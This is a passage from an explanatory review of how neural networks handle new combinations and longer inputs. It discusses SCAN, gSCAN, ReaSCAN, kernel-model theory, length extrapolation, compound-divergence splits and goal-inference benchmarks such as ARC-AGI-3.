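| Simple recurrent, severed | 100.0 / 61.1 | 92.0 / 18.6 | 98.8 / 3.9 |
| GRU, intact | 100.0 / 99.8 | 59.1 / 55.9 | 88.0 / 21.9 |
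| GRU, severed | 100.0 / 51.2 | 90.8 / 16.9 | 99.0 / 3.2 |
| LSTM, intact | 100.0 / 99.1 | 83.8 / 48.3 | 62.2 / 12.5 |
| LSTM, severed | 100.0 / 38.9 | 57.6 / 17.2 | 86.1 / 1.9 |

On the random split, some networks with perfect SCAN scores solved almost all of NACS, while others solved about half of it. On the other two tests, the severed networks were often ahead on SCAN but far behind on NACS.

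The pattern has exceptions. Severing the LSTM lowered its SCAN score on "turn left". With no added "jump" commands, severing the GRU lowered its score from 12.5% to 0.7%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and some scores varied widely between runs.

Bastings and colleagues considered NACS more realistic because they expected practical tasks such as machine translation to need memory of earlier outputs. In their own English–French experiment, though, severing the GRU lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, only from 32.1 to 30.2. NACS apparently requires far more of this memory than translating short sentences does. NACS also leaves the actions as independent as before, since the new dependence is between the words of the answer.

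### What a model that adds can and cannot predict

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) works out mathematically which new combinations a simple learner can handle. The theory concerns kernel models, which represent inputs in a fixed way and learn only how much weight to give each training example. To respond to a new input, the model adds up contributions from the training examples. Similar examples contribute more, and the kernel is the function that measures similarity. Very wide neural networks and networks that start with large weights behave approximately like kernel models, because their internal representations hardly change during training.

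Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. Suppose the model has seen red things and circles, but never a red circle. No training example shares both components with the new input, so the contributions come from three sources:

1. All the examples together contribute a constant.
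2. The red examples contribute an extra amount that depends only on "red".
3. The circles contribute an extra amount that depends only on "circle".

With the constant absorbed into the other two terms, the prediction is f₁(red) + f₂(circle). The model can also use a third term, f₁₂(red, circle), for a combination it has seen. Like the configural cue, this term lets the model memorize any training set, but it is missing for every new pair.

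#### Two four-cell examples

Numbers of actions in SCAN commands show what this restriction means. In each grid, the model knows three cells and has to predict the fourth by addition. In the first, the two phrases stand side by side:

| | "… and run" | "… and run twice" |
|---|---|---|
| "walk" | 2 | 3 |
| "walk thrice" | 4 | ? |

Replacing "run" with "run twice" adds 1 in the top row, so the model adds 1 in the bottom row and predicts 5, which is correct. In the second grid, one word operates on the result of the others:

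| | once | twice |
|---|---|---|
| "run" | 1 | 2 |
| "run around left" | 8 | ? |

"Twice" again adds 1 in the top row, so the model predicts 9. The right answer is 16, because "twice" doubles whatever it applies to. The second command is still linear in the sense of the SCAN rules, since its count follows from the count for "run around left". But it isn't additive, because how much "twice" adds depends on the other words.

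So "linear" covers more than "additive". For instance, Qi and colleagues count HINT's arithmetic, which includes multiplication, as elemental, but multiplication is non-additive by Lippl and Stachenfeld's definition.

Judging whether two items belong to the same hidden group is also non-additive. Suppose there are two groups, and a model learns that A matches B, A doesn't match E, and D doesn't match B, so D and E must be in the same group. If 1 means "same" and −1 means "different", an additive model scores D and E as (D, B) + (A, E) − (A, B) = −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so it strongly predicts "different". The task has the same structure as XOR. Putting items in order, however, is additive, because the model can give each item a rank and compare the ranks.

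#### Interactions the model has practiced

With three or more components, a kernel model can also use pairs of components that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld illustrate this with a task in which a context cue determines whether the answer is the category of the first feature (context 1) or the second (context 2).

The context interacts with the features, but a sum can still solve the task for new combinations of the two features if each feature has appeared in training with each context. One term gives the first feature's category in context 1 and zero in context 2, and another gives the second feature's category in context 2 and zero in context 1. In principle, then, a sum can handle an interaction if the interacting pairs have appeared in training.

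#### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

Even on additive tasks, kernel models can fail in two ways. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the first a memorization leak. Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and these usually spread each answer across all the available terms, so part of the answer comes from a term for the specific pair. For a new pair that part is missing, so the prediction is too small.

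For one family of addition tasks, they derived the exact effect. The model predicts m(v₁ + v₂) instead of v₁ + v₂, where

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

S is the share of the representation devoted to each single component, and p is the number of values that appear with every possible partner in training. Suppose the values run from −4 to 4 and S is 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for the pair. If training includes only pairs that contain a 0, p is 1 and m is 2/3, so the model's output for 3 + 4 is about 4.7. If training includes every pair with a −1, 0 or 1, p is 3 and the output rises to 6. The leak disappears only when S is 0.5, which leaves nothing for the pair.

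The second failure is shortcut bias, in which the model relies on a clue that works in training but not in the test. In the hardest version of the context task, training leaves out every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Three kinds of feature combination remain:

| First feature indicates | Second feature indicates | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 |
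|---|---|---|---|
| category 1 | category 1 | 1 | 1 |
| category 1 | category 2 | 1 | 2 |
| category 2 | category 2 | 2 | 2 |

A model that answers 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 is right in four of the six cells, so it can ignore the features in those four and memorize the other two. This shortcut is wrong in every case that was left out. Kernel models got either all of the test cases right or none, depending on how they represented the inputs.

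#### Beyond kernel models

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on convolutional networks, residual networks (deep networks with connections that skip layers) and Vision Transformers, using images to represent the components. On additive tasks, a sum of learned values predicted the networks' answers to new combinations very well. The networks' answers to addition problems were too small by a roughly constant factor, and in the hardest context task they scored below chance, as expected from the shortcut.

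The match is qualitative. The convolutional networks' representations changed substantially during training, so the theory doesn't strictly apply to them, and the exact formula did not fit their errors.

Networks that learn new representations can also avoid the limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a network with one hidden layer on the grouping task. It failed on new pairs when its initial weights were large, which kept it close to a kernel model, but succeeded when they were small. In the successful network, items from the same group came to share the same weights, so a unit that had learned about A with B and B with C also responded correctly to A with C. A convolutional network also learned a version of the task with images of digits, but only when the digits were far enough apart.

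*Assign and Add* (2026) describes another way to generalize. A small Transformer learned to look up the values of variables and to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. It handled new problems by combining the two separately learned modules.

Pretrained language models can still show some of the same tendencies. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) studies rankings with one exception, such as seven items ranked from A to G, except that E beats C. A kernel model can memorize the exception, but this distorts its ranks and can cause errors in other comparisons. When Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned language models on such rankings, the models generally followed the order for new pairs but also made the kinds of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

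### The case for linear tasks

The main argument for linear tasks is that they isolate recombination. If a network fails on a task whose parts hardly affect one another, difficulty with interactions can't be the reason. The LSTM that scored about 2% on the around-right split only had to combine familiar words, without tracking a changing board.

Linear structure also gives a standard for how much data should be enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) considers image models that represent an object as a sum of parts, one for each concept, such as color or shape. It proves that a simple classifier then needs only two combinations for each value of a concept. With ten colors and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80. A network that fails with far more data probably lacks such a representation, at least for the new combinations.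 *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations they have already been exposed to.

A model can still fail on a linear task for other reasons. In simulated worlds with known additive laws, *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) found that generalization could be gradual, sudden or absent, depending on how the training evidence was organized. This fits the view that many failures come from the training data.

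Recombination is also harder than the word "linear" suggests. In the add-jump split, none of the commands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" has JUMP as its second action. A learner that adds up a contribution from each word will therefore wrongly predict that "jump twice" doesn't either. To get it right, the learner has to apply "twice" to whatever "jump" means. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory doesn't cover outputs of varying length, so it can't explain why real networks failed this test, but the example shows that the task requires more than addition.

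Linear tests are still hard enough to be useful. In 2026, the meta-trained network of Willkomm and colleagues failed on a chain of two rules. The function words in that chain join phrases without changing anything inside them, as SCAN's "and" and "after" do, except that they can be nested.

High scores on linear tasks are less informative, because the largest TranSGrid network did well when actions had separate effects and much worse when the actions interacted.

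Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a test that keeps the control of a linear task but requires more than adding up familiar pairs. They give each context two interchangeable cues, and training pairs some features with only one of them. To solve the new cases, a learner has to discover that the two cues mean the same thing and apply what it learned with one to the other. A kernel model can't do this, because it has no value for the missing pair of cue and feature.

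## Is handling longer sequences the right test? Productivity

A length test is easy to build because the designer doesn't have to decide which combinations of parts matter. The designer sorts the examples by length, trains the network on the shorter ones and tests it on the rest. The same method works for navigation commands, string editing, arithmetic and board puzzles. It also fits the old idea that people can store only so many words and rules, so they must build an open-ended supply of sentences from them. Hupkes and colleagues trace this idea through the linguist Noam Chomsky to Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote that language makes "infinite use of finite means". *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) similarly argues that a network has to learn the underlying structure of a task robustly to handle much larger inputs than it trained on.

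But a network can fail on longer sequences for several reasons, which exact-match accuracy doesn't distinguish. It may stop too soon, lose track of its place at positions it never saw in training, make a single error in a long output, or lack a rule that the short examples don't illustrate.

### The SCAN length split

In SCAN's length split, models train on commands that require up to 22 actions and are tested on commands that require 24 or more. Lake and Baroni's two-layer LSTM scored 13.8% on this split. The best of their 180 designs on this split, a small GRU with attention, scored 20.8%.

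The LSTM's correct outputs were almost all among the shortest in the test set, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. Every command it got right had eight or nine words, as did every training command with 20 or more actions. It therefore failed on the four-word command "jump around left thrice", which requires 24 actions.

This command combines "around" and "thrice" with a verb other than "turn", a combination that the split keeps out of training. By the rules of the grammar, 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain this combination. A network that could produce outputs of any length but couldn't work out the missing combination would get at most the other 776 commands right, a score of 19.8%.

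The count also offers an explanation for the sharp drop:

| Actions required | Test commands | Commands without the missing combination |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 336 | 328 |
| 25 | 448 | 256 |
| 26 | 512 | 0 |

Accuracy falls exactly where the missing combination becomes unavoidable. *Compositional Generalization by Learning Analytical Expressions* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2020) therefore classifies the length split as a test of systematicity. To test productivity, it introduces SCAN-ext, in which training commands contain at most two "and"s and test commands contain up to nine. The paper's model, which repeatedly translates a phrase and replaces it with a variable, scored 100% on both tests, so the training data were sufficient for a learner with variables built in.

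### Learning when to stop

If all the training answers end by the 22nd action, a decoder may learn to produce its end-of-sequence marker around there. Lake and Baroni tested this by giving their networks the correct output length. The LSTM's accuracy rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%, but the GRU's rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even with the length given, the GRU's accuracy fell from about 96% on commands that required 24 actions to 23% on those that required 48.

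In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning when to stop also harms what a network learns about the content. They trained some networks with the end marker and others without it, then made both produce outputs of the correct length. On SCAN's original length split, LSTMs trained without the marker scored 61%, compared with 18% for those trained with it. Forcing the correct length at test time was therefore not enough to undo the effect of training with the marker.

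The networks' internal states suggest why. When an LSTM was trained on SCAN with an end marker, its state stayed in one region once the marker became the most probable output, instead of moving on to the next action. Newman and colleagues call this a length attractor. In a simpler task, closing nested brackets, the states of LSTMs trained with the marker also spread out according to position in the sequence, and beyond the training lengths they drifted to the edge of the range seen in training or left it.

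The effect was weaker in other experiments. Transformers on the original SCAN split scored 53% with the marker and 58% without it, again with the correct length supplied. In German–English translation, removing the marker did not consistently help. A network without a marker can't be used by itself, because it needs an outside signal to stop.

The translation of "jump around left thrice" is LTURN JUMP repeated twelve times. If a network is given the output length, it can get this right by starting the pattern and repeating it until it reaches that length, even if it hasn't learned how many repetitions "thrice" requires. Newman and colleagues observed that their networks without the marker succeeded by repeating the last few actions as needed.

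The grammar lets us count the test commands this strategy could get right. In 1,512 commands, the missing combination comes last in the output and nowhere else. In another 96, the combination comes earlier but the whole output repeats the same two actions, as in "jump around left thrice and jump left". Adding the 776 commands that lack the combination gives 2,384, or 60.8% of the test. The scores of 58%, 60.2% and 61% are all close to that figure.

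The match could be partly coincidence, since neither paper breaks down the errors in this way. Lake and Baroni's GRU must also have done more than repeat, because it solved 22.8% of the commands with 48 actions, and repetition alone would solve only 12.5%. But a score of about 60% with the length supplied is weak evidence that a network understood the new combination.

Newer experiments often still use a single score for whether a model produces the right content and whether it stops at the right point. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks to add binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tests them on numbers with up to 60. An answer counts as correct only if every digit and the end marker are correct.

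### Unfamiliar positions

Transformers have a further difficulty with length. They process all the words of an input in parallel, so they need added information about order. With absolute position encodings, each position in the sequence has its own code, and training doesn't cover the codes for positions beyond the end of the longest example. Relative encodings represent the distance between two words, and most of those distances also occur in short examples.

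Csordás and colleagues identified absolute encodings as the main cause of the stopping problem in Transformers. They compared the two kinds on SCAN while raising the maximum length of the training outputs. The table shows their results for a Transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer, along with counts that follow from the grammar:

| Longest training output | Training commands with the missing combination | Test commands without it | Accuracy, absolute | Accuracy, relative |
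|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions | 0 | 19.8% | 2% | 20% |
| 24 actions | 8 | 12.5% | 5% | 12% |
| 25 actions | 200 | 6.1% | 14% | 71% |
| 26 actions | 712 | 7.3% | 21% | 100% |

In the first two rows, accuracy with relative encodings almost equals the share of test commands without the missing combination, as one would expect if the network could already handle longer outputs but not the new phrase. The eight examples in the second row, which show the phrase only by itself, did not help. The network needed to see the phrase joined to others, and it did better with 712 examples than with 200.

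### More steps, more chances to fail

The string-editing task PCFG SET has a length test with fewer gaps of this kind. Hupkes and colleagues trained networks on about 81,000 instructions with up to eight functions, such as "swap" and "repeat", and tested them on about 11,000 instructions with nine to 35 functions.

Longer instructions would lower the scores even if the networks had no special trouble with length, because each function is another chance to make a mistake. A rough estimate is possible from the ordinary test, where instructions contain 5.1 functions on average. If every function has the same chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the Transformer's 92% implies 98.4% per function. At 11.5 functions, the average in the length test, accuracy would then be about 83%:

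| Network | Ordinary test | Estimate for the length test | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 79% | 59% | 30% |
| Convolutional | 85% | 69% | 31% |
| Transformer | 92% | 83% | 50% |

So accumulated errors explain only part of the decline, and stopping too early explains little of the rest. Hupkes and colleagues found that 22% of the LSTM's wrong answers were pieces of the right one, compared with 6% for the convolutional network and 8% for the Transformer.

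They also compared these scores with those of networks whose training included some long instructions. At any given number of functions, the LSTM and the convolutional network did about equally well with or without the long examples, so long instructions were hard for them even after they had trained on some. The Transformer did worse without the long examples at every number of functions, which is clearer evidence of trouble with unfamiliar lengths. These results are from 2019, and Csordás and colleagues later raised the Transformer's score to 85%.

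### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Transformers generalize to much longer inputs on some tasks but not on others that look just as simple. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains much of this with C-RASP, a very limited programming language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add, subtract and compare such counts, and look a fixed distance back. For example, one program can decide whether a string of any length has more a's than b's by counting each letter and comparing the totals.

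Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has a program of this kind, an idealized training procedure will eventually produce Transformers that are correct on inputs twice as long as those in training. They then trained real Transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Huang and colleagues had found a program for 13 of these languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The Transformers succeeded on the longer inputs for the 13 languages with a program and failed for the other four.

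In copying, the difference is whether letters repeat. To copy C, A, T, a network can look up the letter it just wrote and write the one that follows it in the original. This works at any length as long as no letter repeats. In B, A, N, A, N, A, the letter A is followed by N twice and by the end of the word once, so the lookup no longer gives one answer. The network then has to track its exact position in the original, which C-RASP programs can't do for strings of unlimited length.

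In the proof, one person sees the first half of a string and another sees the second. For any task within the theory's limits, the first person can pass on everything the second needs in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Ten binary digits are enough to send a count up to 1,000, but not the exact order of 1,000 arbitrary letters. The same argument shows that adding numbers of unlimited length is outside the theory's limits.

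Neither the size of a rule nor how easily people follow it predicts whether a model can apply it to longer sequences. Parity, which asks whether a string contains an even number of a's, requires only flipping a switch at every a. Transformers have long had trouble extending it to longer strings, while LSTMs do well across all 17 languages. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) compares two languages that are even more alike. One consists of strings built from "ab" and "bbaa", the other of strings built from "ab" and "aabb". Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols differ greatly in how well they generalize to longer strings in the two languages. The paper also gives an exact test for which regular languages have a C-RASP program, and this test predicted the Transformers' success better than earlier classifications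 did.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far but describes a serious gap. The theory predicts that training on long enough inputs will work, but no general method can calculate how long they must be. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) likewise stresses that the guarantees assume an idealized form of learning.

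The training data and schedule also matter in practice. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) reports that model size and the number of examples often don't determine whether a network can extend a task to longer sequences. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that both the number and length of examples matter, and that a few long strings can help more than many short ones.

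The right amount of training depends on the test. On COGS, stopping early had hidden much of what networks could learn. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), however, training for too long made language models worse at texts longer than those they had trained on. With a standard setup, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, greatly reduced the problem.

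### Length without new combinations, and new combinations without length

A network can handle much longer sequences without combining anything in a new way, as Newman and colleagues' bracket task shows. The test strings were about ten times as long as the training strings but no more deeply nested, and the training strings were long enough to include every depth several times. In one version, networks trained without a marker for the end of the string scored 98% on the paper's measure of closing brackets correctly, against 68% for those trained with it. The better networks had learned to keep doing something familiar for longer, which is useful.

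Networks can also fail on new combinations that are no longer than their training examples, and a benchmark that varied only length would miss these failures. Loula and colleagues' LSTM usually failed on commands containing "around right" when training left out that phrase, even though "run around right" requires only eight actions. The meta-trained network that Willkomm and colleagues examined failed to chain two rules it had practiced, in queries no longer than those in training. The largest network did much worse on TranSGrid than on random problems of similar length within the training range.

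Length tests are still needed where a rule can apply to its own result. A learner with separate patterns for one and two levels of nesting would understand both "she knows that it's raining" and "he believes that she knows that it's raining". Only a deeper sentence can distinguish this learner from one with a general rule for "that". The training set for such a test should include every pair of rules that the test combines, so that depth is the only new element. SCAN's length split doesn't meet this condition.

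### Splitting by combinations

The calculated splits of Keysers and colleagues don't use length to divide the data. Their full name is maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. The compounds are the ways in which the rules that generate an example fit together, and the rules themselves are called atoms. Keysers and colleagues use the same formula to compare the atoms and the compounds in training and test:

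D = 1 − Σ pᵅ q¹⁻ᵅ

Here p is an item's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all items. D is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no items in common. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

Because the exponent α is small, D depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. Suppose two compounds are equally common in the test set. If they make up 99% and 1% of the training set, D is about 0.13. If the rarer one is absent from training, D rises to about 0.46. With α at 0.5, the same change would raise D only from 0.23 to 0.29.

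A program builds the split by adding examples one at a time to the training or test set, choosing those that bring both divergences closest to their targets. On MCD splits, compound divergence was about 0.7 and atom divergence at most 0.02. Keysers and colleagues tested three networks, an LSTM with attention and two kinds of Transformer. All three scored over 97% on random splits of CFQ and SCAN, but on the MCD splits they scored 15–19% on CFQ and 1–6% on SCAN.

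Across splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and the ratio of training to test lengths for only 11–22%. But training outputs were still shorter than test outputs in SCAN's maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits, averaging 63–76% of their length, compared with 37% in a length split. On one CFQ split, the networks made more errors on longer sequences, and their wrong answers were about 20% too short.

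Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy rose with compound divergence in their SCAN variants, with a correlation of 0.94 for the held-out verb. They conclude that compound divergence is too vague a measure to assess splits in general.

Unlike the experiment Keysers and colleagues proposed, theirs added words to the training data that also increased atom divergence, which MCD splits keep close to zero. But Keysers and colleagues had found that larger differences in atoms generally lowered accuracy, so the higher divergence alone doesn't explain why accuracy rose. The greater type diversity of the training data is the more likely reason.

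Compound divergence also doesn't measure how strongly the parts affect one another. CFQ's rules apply the same way regardless of context, so even its hardest split tests new combinations of parts but not interactions between them.

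## Who finds the sequence of actions? Explicit goals

Tasks differ in how much of the solution the input gives away:

- **Action-explicit goals** state the actions and their order. SCAN, PCFG SET and HINT all have goals of this kind. "Append swap F G H , repeat I J" is a list of operations to carry out, and so is (3+2)×8.
- **Outcome goals** describe only the state to reach. TranSGrid shows a target board. In Blocksworld, a classic planning problem, the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given arrangement, moving one block at a time.
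- **Unstated goals** leave even the outcome open. In the games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from 2026, players have to find out by experiment what their actions do and what counts as winning.

A problem with three blocks shows what an outcome goal adds. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the solver starts by putting B on C, A ends up buried under both. If the solver clears A and puts it on B first, A has to come off again before B can move. The shortest solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Each half of the goal is easy by itself, but achieving either half too early gets in the way of the other. A solver given these three moves as a list would not face this difficulty.

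### The cost of searching

Carrying out nine given moves in TranSGrid takes nine steps. Finding them could mean searching about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ sequences, because there are 86 moves to choose from at each step. A computer that tried a billion sequences per second would take about eight years to search them all.

A large number of possible outputs doesn't by itself make the right one hard to find. SCAN's six actions can form about 78 billion 14-action sequences, but the command "jump opposite left twice after run around right" specifies one of them and how to build it.

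Every TranSGrid move has a reverse, so a program can search forward five moves from the starting board and backward four from the target, then look for a board that appears in both searches. It would try about 4.8 billion sequences, some 54 million times fewer than if it tried every nine-move sequence. The computation needed to reach an outcome goal therefore depends on the search method as well as the number of moves.

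### gSCAN, a halfway case

gSCAN combines the two kinds of goal. In "pull the small red circle while spinning", the words "the small red circle" identify a place to reach and leave the route to the learner, but "while spinning" says what to do on the way.

The world is usually a six-by-six grid containing the agent and several objects. Each object has one of four colors, one of three shapes and one of four sizes. The network receives this information as symbols, not as a picture, and outputs a sequence of actions chosen from walk, push, pull, stay, L_turn and R_turn.

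Suppose the agent faces east and the command is "walk to a blue square". If the square is one cell to the west and one to the south, the correct answer is L_turn L_turn walk L_turn walk. The command mentions no turns, and if the square were somewhere else, the same words would require different actions.

Other words depend on the world too. A circle counts as "small" only if a larger one is present. The agent has to push an object until it meets a wall or another object. Moving the object one cell takes one push for sizes 1 and 2 but two pushes for sizes 3 and 4. "Cautiously" means looking left and right before each step, and "while spinning" means making four left turns before moving.

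Walking to the target takes almost no search. The agent can be in any of 36 cells and face any of four directions, which makes only 144 combinations, and going along the row and then the column always works. Qi and colleagues make the similar point that the route usually follows directly once the learner knows the target.

#### The splits and the scores

Ruis and colleagues tested a recurrent network that used a convolutional network to read the grid. They also trained it with GECA, a method that had worked well on SCAN. GECA makes extra training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. For example, from "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat danced", it would generate "the wug danced".

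A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, tested a Transformer in which the command and the grid could influence each other's encoding. (They are a different group from Qi and colleagues.) The table shows exact-match accuracy in percent:

| What training leaves out | Recurrent network | With GECA | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (random split) | 98 | 88 | 100 |
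| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55 | 35 | 100 |
| Red squares as targets | 24 | 79 | 99 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calling a circle of size 2 "small" | 35 | 33 | 99 |
| Pushing squares of size 3 | 93 | 86 | 100 |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 23 | 12 | 22 |
| Sequences of more than 15 actions | 2 | – | – |

Some of the middling scores from 2020 overstate what the network had learned. When the command gave the color of the small circle as well as its size, the recurrent network was right 53% of the time. Each grid contained two circles of that color, so choosing between them at random would be right about half the time. The 55% for yellow squares is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 39 points.

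The result for "pull while spinning" is harder to excuse. Training included about 69,000 examples with "pull" and 66,000 with "while spinning", but none with both. SCAN's around-right split has the same kind of gap.

#### Did methods for SCAN exploit its artifacts?

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the methods that succeed on SCAN "largely exploit artifacts" of the benchmark. Replacing "walk" with "jump" in a SCAN command only changes WALK to JUMP in the answer. A method can solve the add-jump split by treating such words as interchangeable. In gSCAN, replacing "circle" with "square" may send the agent to another part of the grid, and replacing one adverb with another changes the whole sequence.

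GECA's results fit this explanation. It helped a lot with red squares, where swapping "circle" and "square" in the training commands produces the missing phrase. It didn't help on any other split, and it lowered accuracy on the random split.

But GECA was the only such method they tested. They judged that two others, meta-learning and a network designed to treat all verbs alike, couldn't be applied to gSCAN without major changes. This shows that the methods depend on a special feature of SCAN, but their success there may still have involved composition, since recognizing that "jump" behaves like "walk" is part of understanding "jump twice".

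### ReaSCAN's criticism

gSCAN gained a world but lost some of SCAN's demands on language, according to Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *ReaSCAN*. A gSCAN command has a verb, a description of one object and sometimes an adverb, so word order carries no information. One can scramble "walk to the red square cautiously" and still know what it means. The same isn't true of SCAN's "walk twice and jump thrice".

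Many commands also contain more words than the learner needs. If the grid has only one yellow object, "yellow" is enough to find the yellow square. Wu and colleagues counted how often this happens in the yellow-squares test:

| What identifies the target | Share of test examples |
|---|---|
| Color and shape together | 62.7% |
| Color alone | 25.2% |
| Shape alone | 10.6% |
| Either one | 1.4% |

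A network that ignored shape could therefore identify the target without guessing in about 27% of the examples. In the red-squares test, color and shape are both necessary in 62.5% of the examples. So more than a third of the examples in each test don't require the new combination that the test is supposed to measure.

ReaSCAN, their replacement, uses commands such as "walk to the red square that is in the same row as the blue circle". Its grids include objects that a learner would choose if it misread one word, swapped two descriptions or ignored a clause.

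Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, compared several networks on both benchmarks, including a Transformer of their own. Here are the accuracies on the tests with red squares as targets:

| Network | gSCAN | ReaSCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 24% | 15% |
| Recurrent, with a graph of the objects | 80% | 42% |
| Qiu and colleagues' Transformer | 99% | 59% |
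| Sikarwar and colleagues' Transformer | 100% | 93% |

The fall from 99% to 59% suggests that the high gSCAN score partly reflected an easy test. ReaSCAN's longer commands are harder for other reasons too, so the superfluous words can't account for the whole difference. The last row shows that an ordinary Transformer with modest changes could handle most of the added difficulty.

Another ReaSCAN test illustrates the argument about fair training data. Its commands put one clause inside another. For instance, the target might be an object that is in the row of a blue cylinder that is in the column of a green circle. Training commands with two clauses always join them with "and", and both clauses describe the target. Sikarwar and colleagues' network scored only 27% on the nested commands, but 93% of its answers matched those it gave when "and" replaced the second "that is". After training that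 included some of the nested commands, it scored 86% on commands nested one level deeper.

### Finding the target and producing the actions

A network can fail a gSCAN test because it chose the wrong object or because it chose the right one but produced the wrong actions for reaching it. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020), in *Think before you act*, divided the task into finding the target and producing the actions. The tests with yellow squares, red squares and small circles require something new only in finding the target, whereas the tests with adverbs and the south-west direction require new action sequences. They trained a network to predict the target's location before acting. This raised accuracy to about 87% on yellow squares and about 80% on red squares, but did not raise it on the tests that required new action sequences.

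Qiu and colleagues looked at where their Transformer's agent stopped. With "cautiously", it stopped in the correct place 98% of the time, although none of its action sequences were correct. With "pull while spinning", it stopped in the correct place 88% of the time. When the target lay to the south-west, the agent often reached the correct row or the correct column, but never both. In one example, the correct sequence was L_turn L_turn walk L_turn walk, and the network produced R_turn walk.

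Sikarwar and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding the target's location to the command:

| Test | Location not given | Location given |
|---|---|---|
| gSCAN, targets to the south-west | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gSCAN, "cautiously" | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gSCAN, "pull" with "while spinning" | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| ReaSCAN, average of seven tests | 82.2% | 99.9% |

Nearly all the errors on ReaSCAN came from failing to find the target. Knowing the target made almost no difference on these three gSCAN tests, so the difficulty there was in producing the actions.

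Sikarwar and colleagues also showed that a very small network may be enough for the first step. They built a simpler task in which the network only has to locate an object such as "red cylinder". A Transformer with one layer and a single attention head solved it, even when training contained no red circles and the test asked for one. It added a large value to an object's total for each word that matched, so a red cylinder got two large values and a red circle only one. The total is a sum of separate effects, the simplest form of linear composition.

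The adverb tests respond to more varied training. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, divided the work among four networks. One finds the agent and the target, one plans the route, one decides how to push or pull, and one rewrites the result to fit the adverb. They also invented up to 150 extra adverbs for training:

| Training | "Cautiously", five examples | "Pull" with "while spinning" |
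|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1% | 19% |
| Single network, extra adverbs | 76% | 25% |
| Four networks | 11% | 26% |
| Four networks, extra adverbs | 80% | 77% |

Nearly all of the improvement on "cautiously" came from adding one adverb, which meant looking right and then left. Ruis and Lake suspect that the network was adapting its nearest familiar example, much as one would expect from Lake and Baroni's "mix and match" account. Accuracy on south-west targets stayed at 0% in every row. The best score Qiu and colleagues list for that test is 12%, for the specialized network in *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (2020).

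These findings complicate the claim that action-explicit goals remove the hard part of a task. The two adverbs are the most action-explicit words in gSCAN, since each always adds the same routine, yet they remained difficult even after Transformers could find almost any target. The south-west test has an outcome goal, but any program given the effects of a turn and a step would solve it immediately. In all three tests, the networks could not put familiar actions into an unfamiliar order, an ability SCAN already tests.

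### Games that don't state the goal

The puzzle game *Baba Is You* goes further than gSCAN because its rules are word tiles on the board that the player can move. A player who can't reach the winning object may be able to rearrange the tiles to make a different object the winning one. In 2024, Cloos and colleagues turned the game into a benchmark, *Baba Is AI*. Leading models of the time that accepted images, including GPT-4o, failed badly when they had to change and combine rules, though those models are now long out of date.

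ARC-AGI-3 provides even less information. Chollet (2026) describes it as a set of new, turn-based environments in which the player receives no instructions and has to explore, infer the goal, learn how the environment works and plan a series of actions. People could solve every environment, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts by these two early models. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. In one common failure, a model understood what an action did locally but formed a false picture of the game as a whole.

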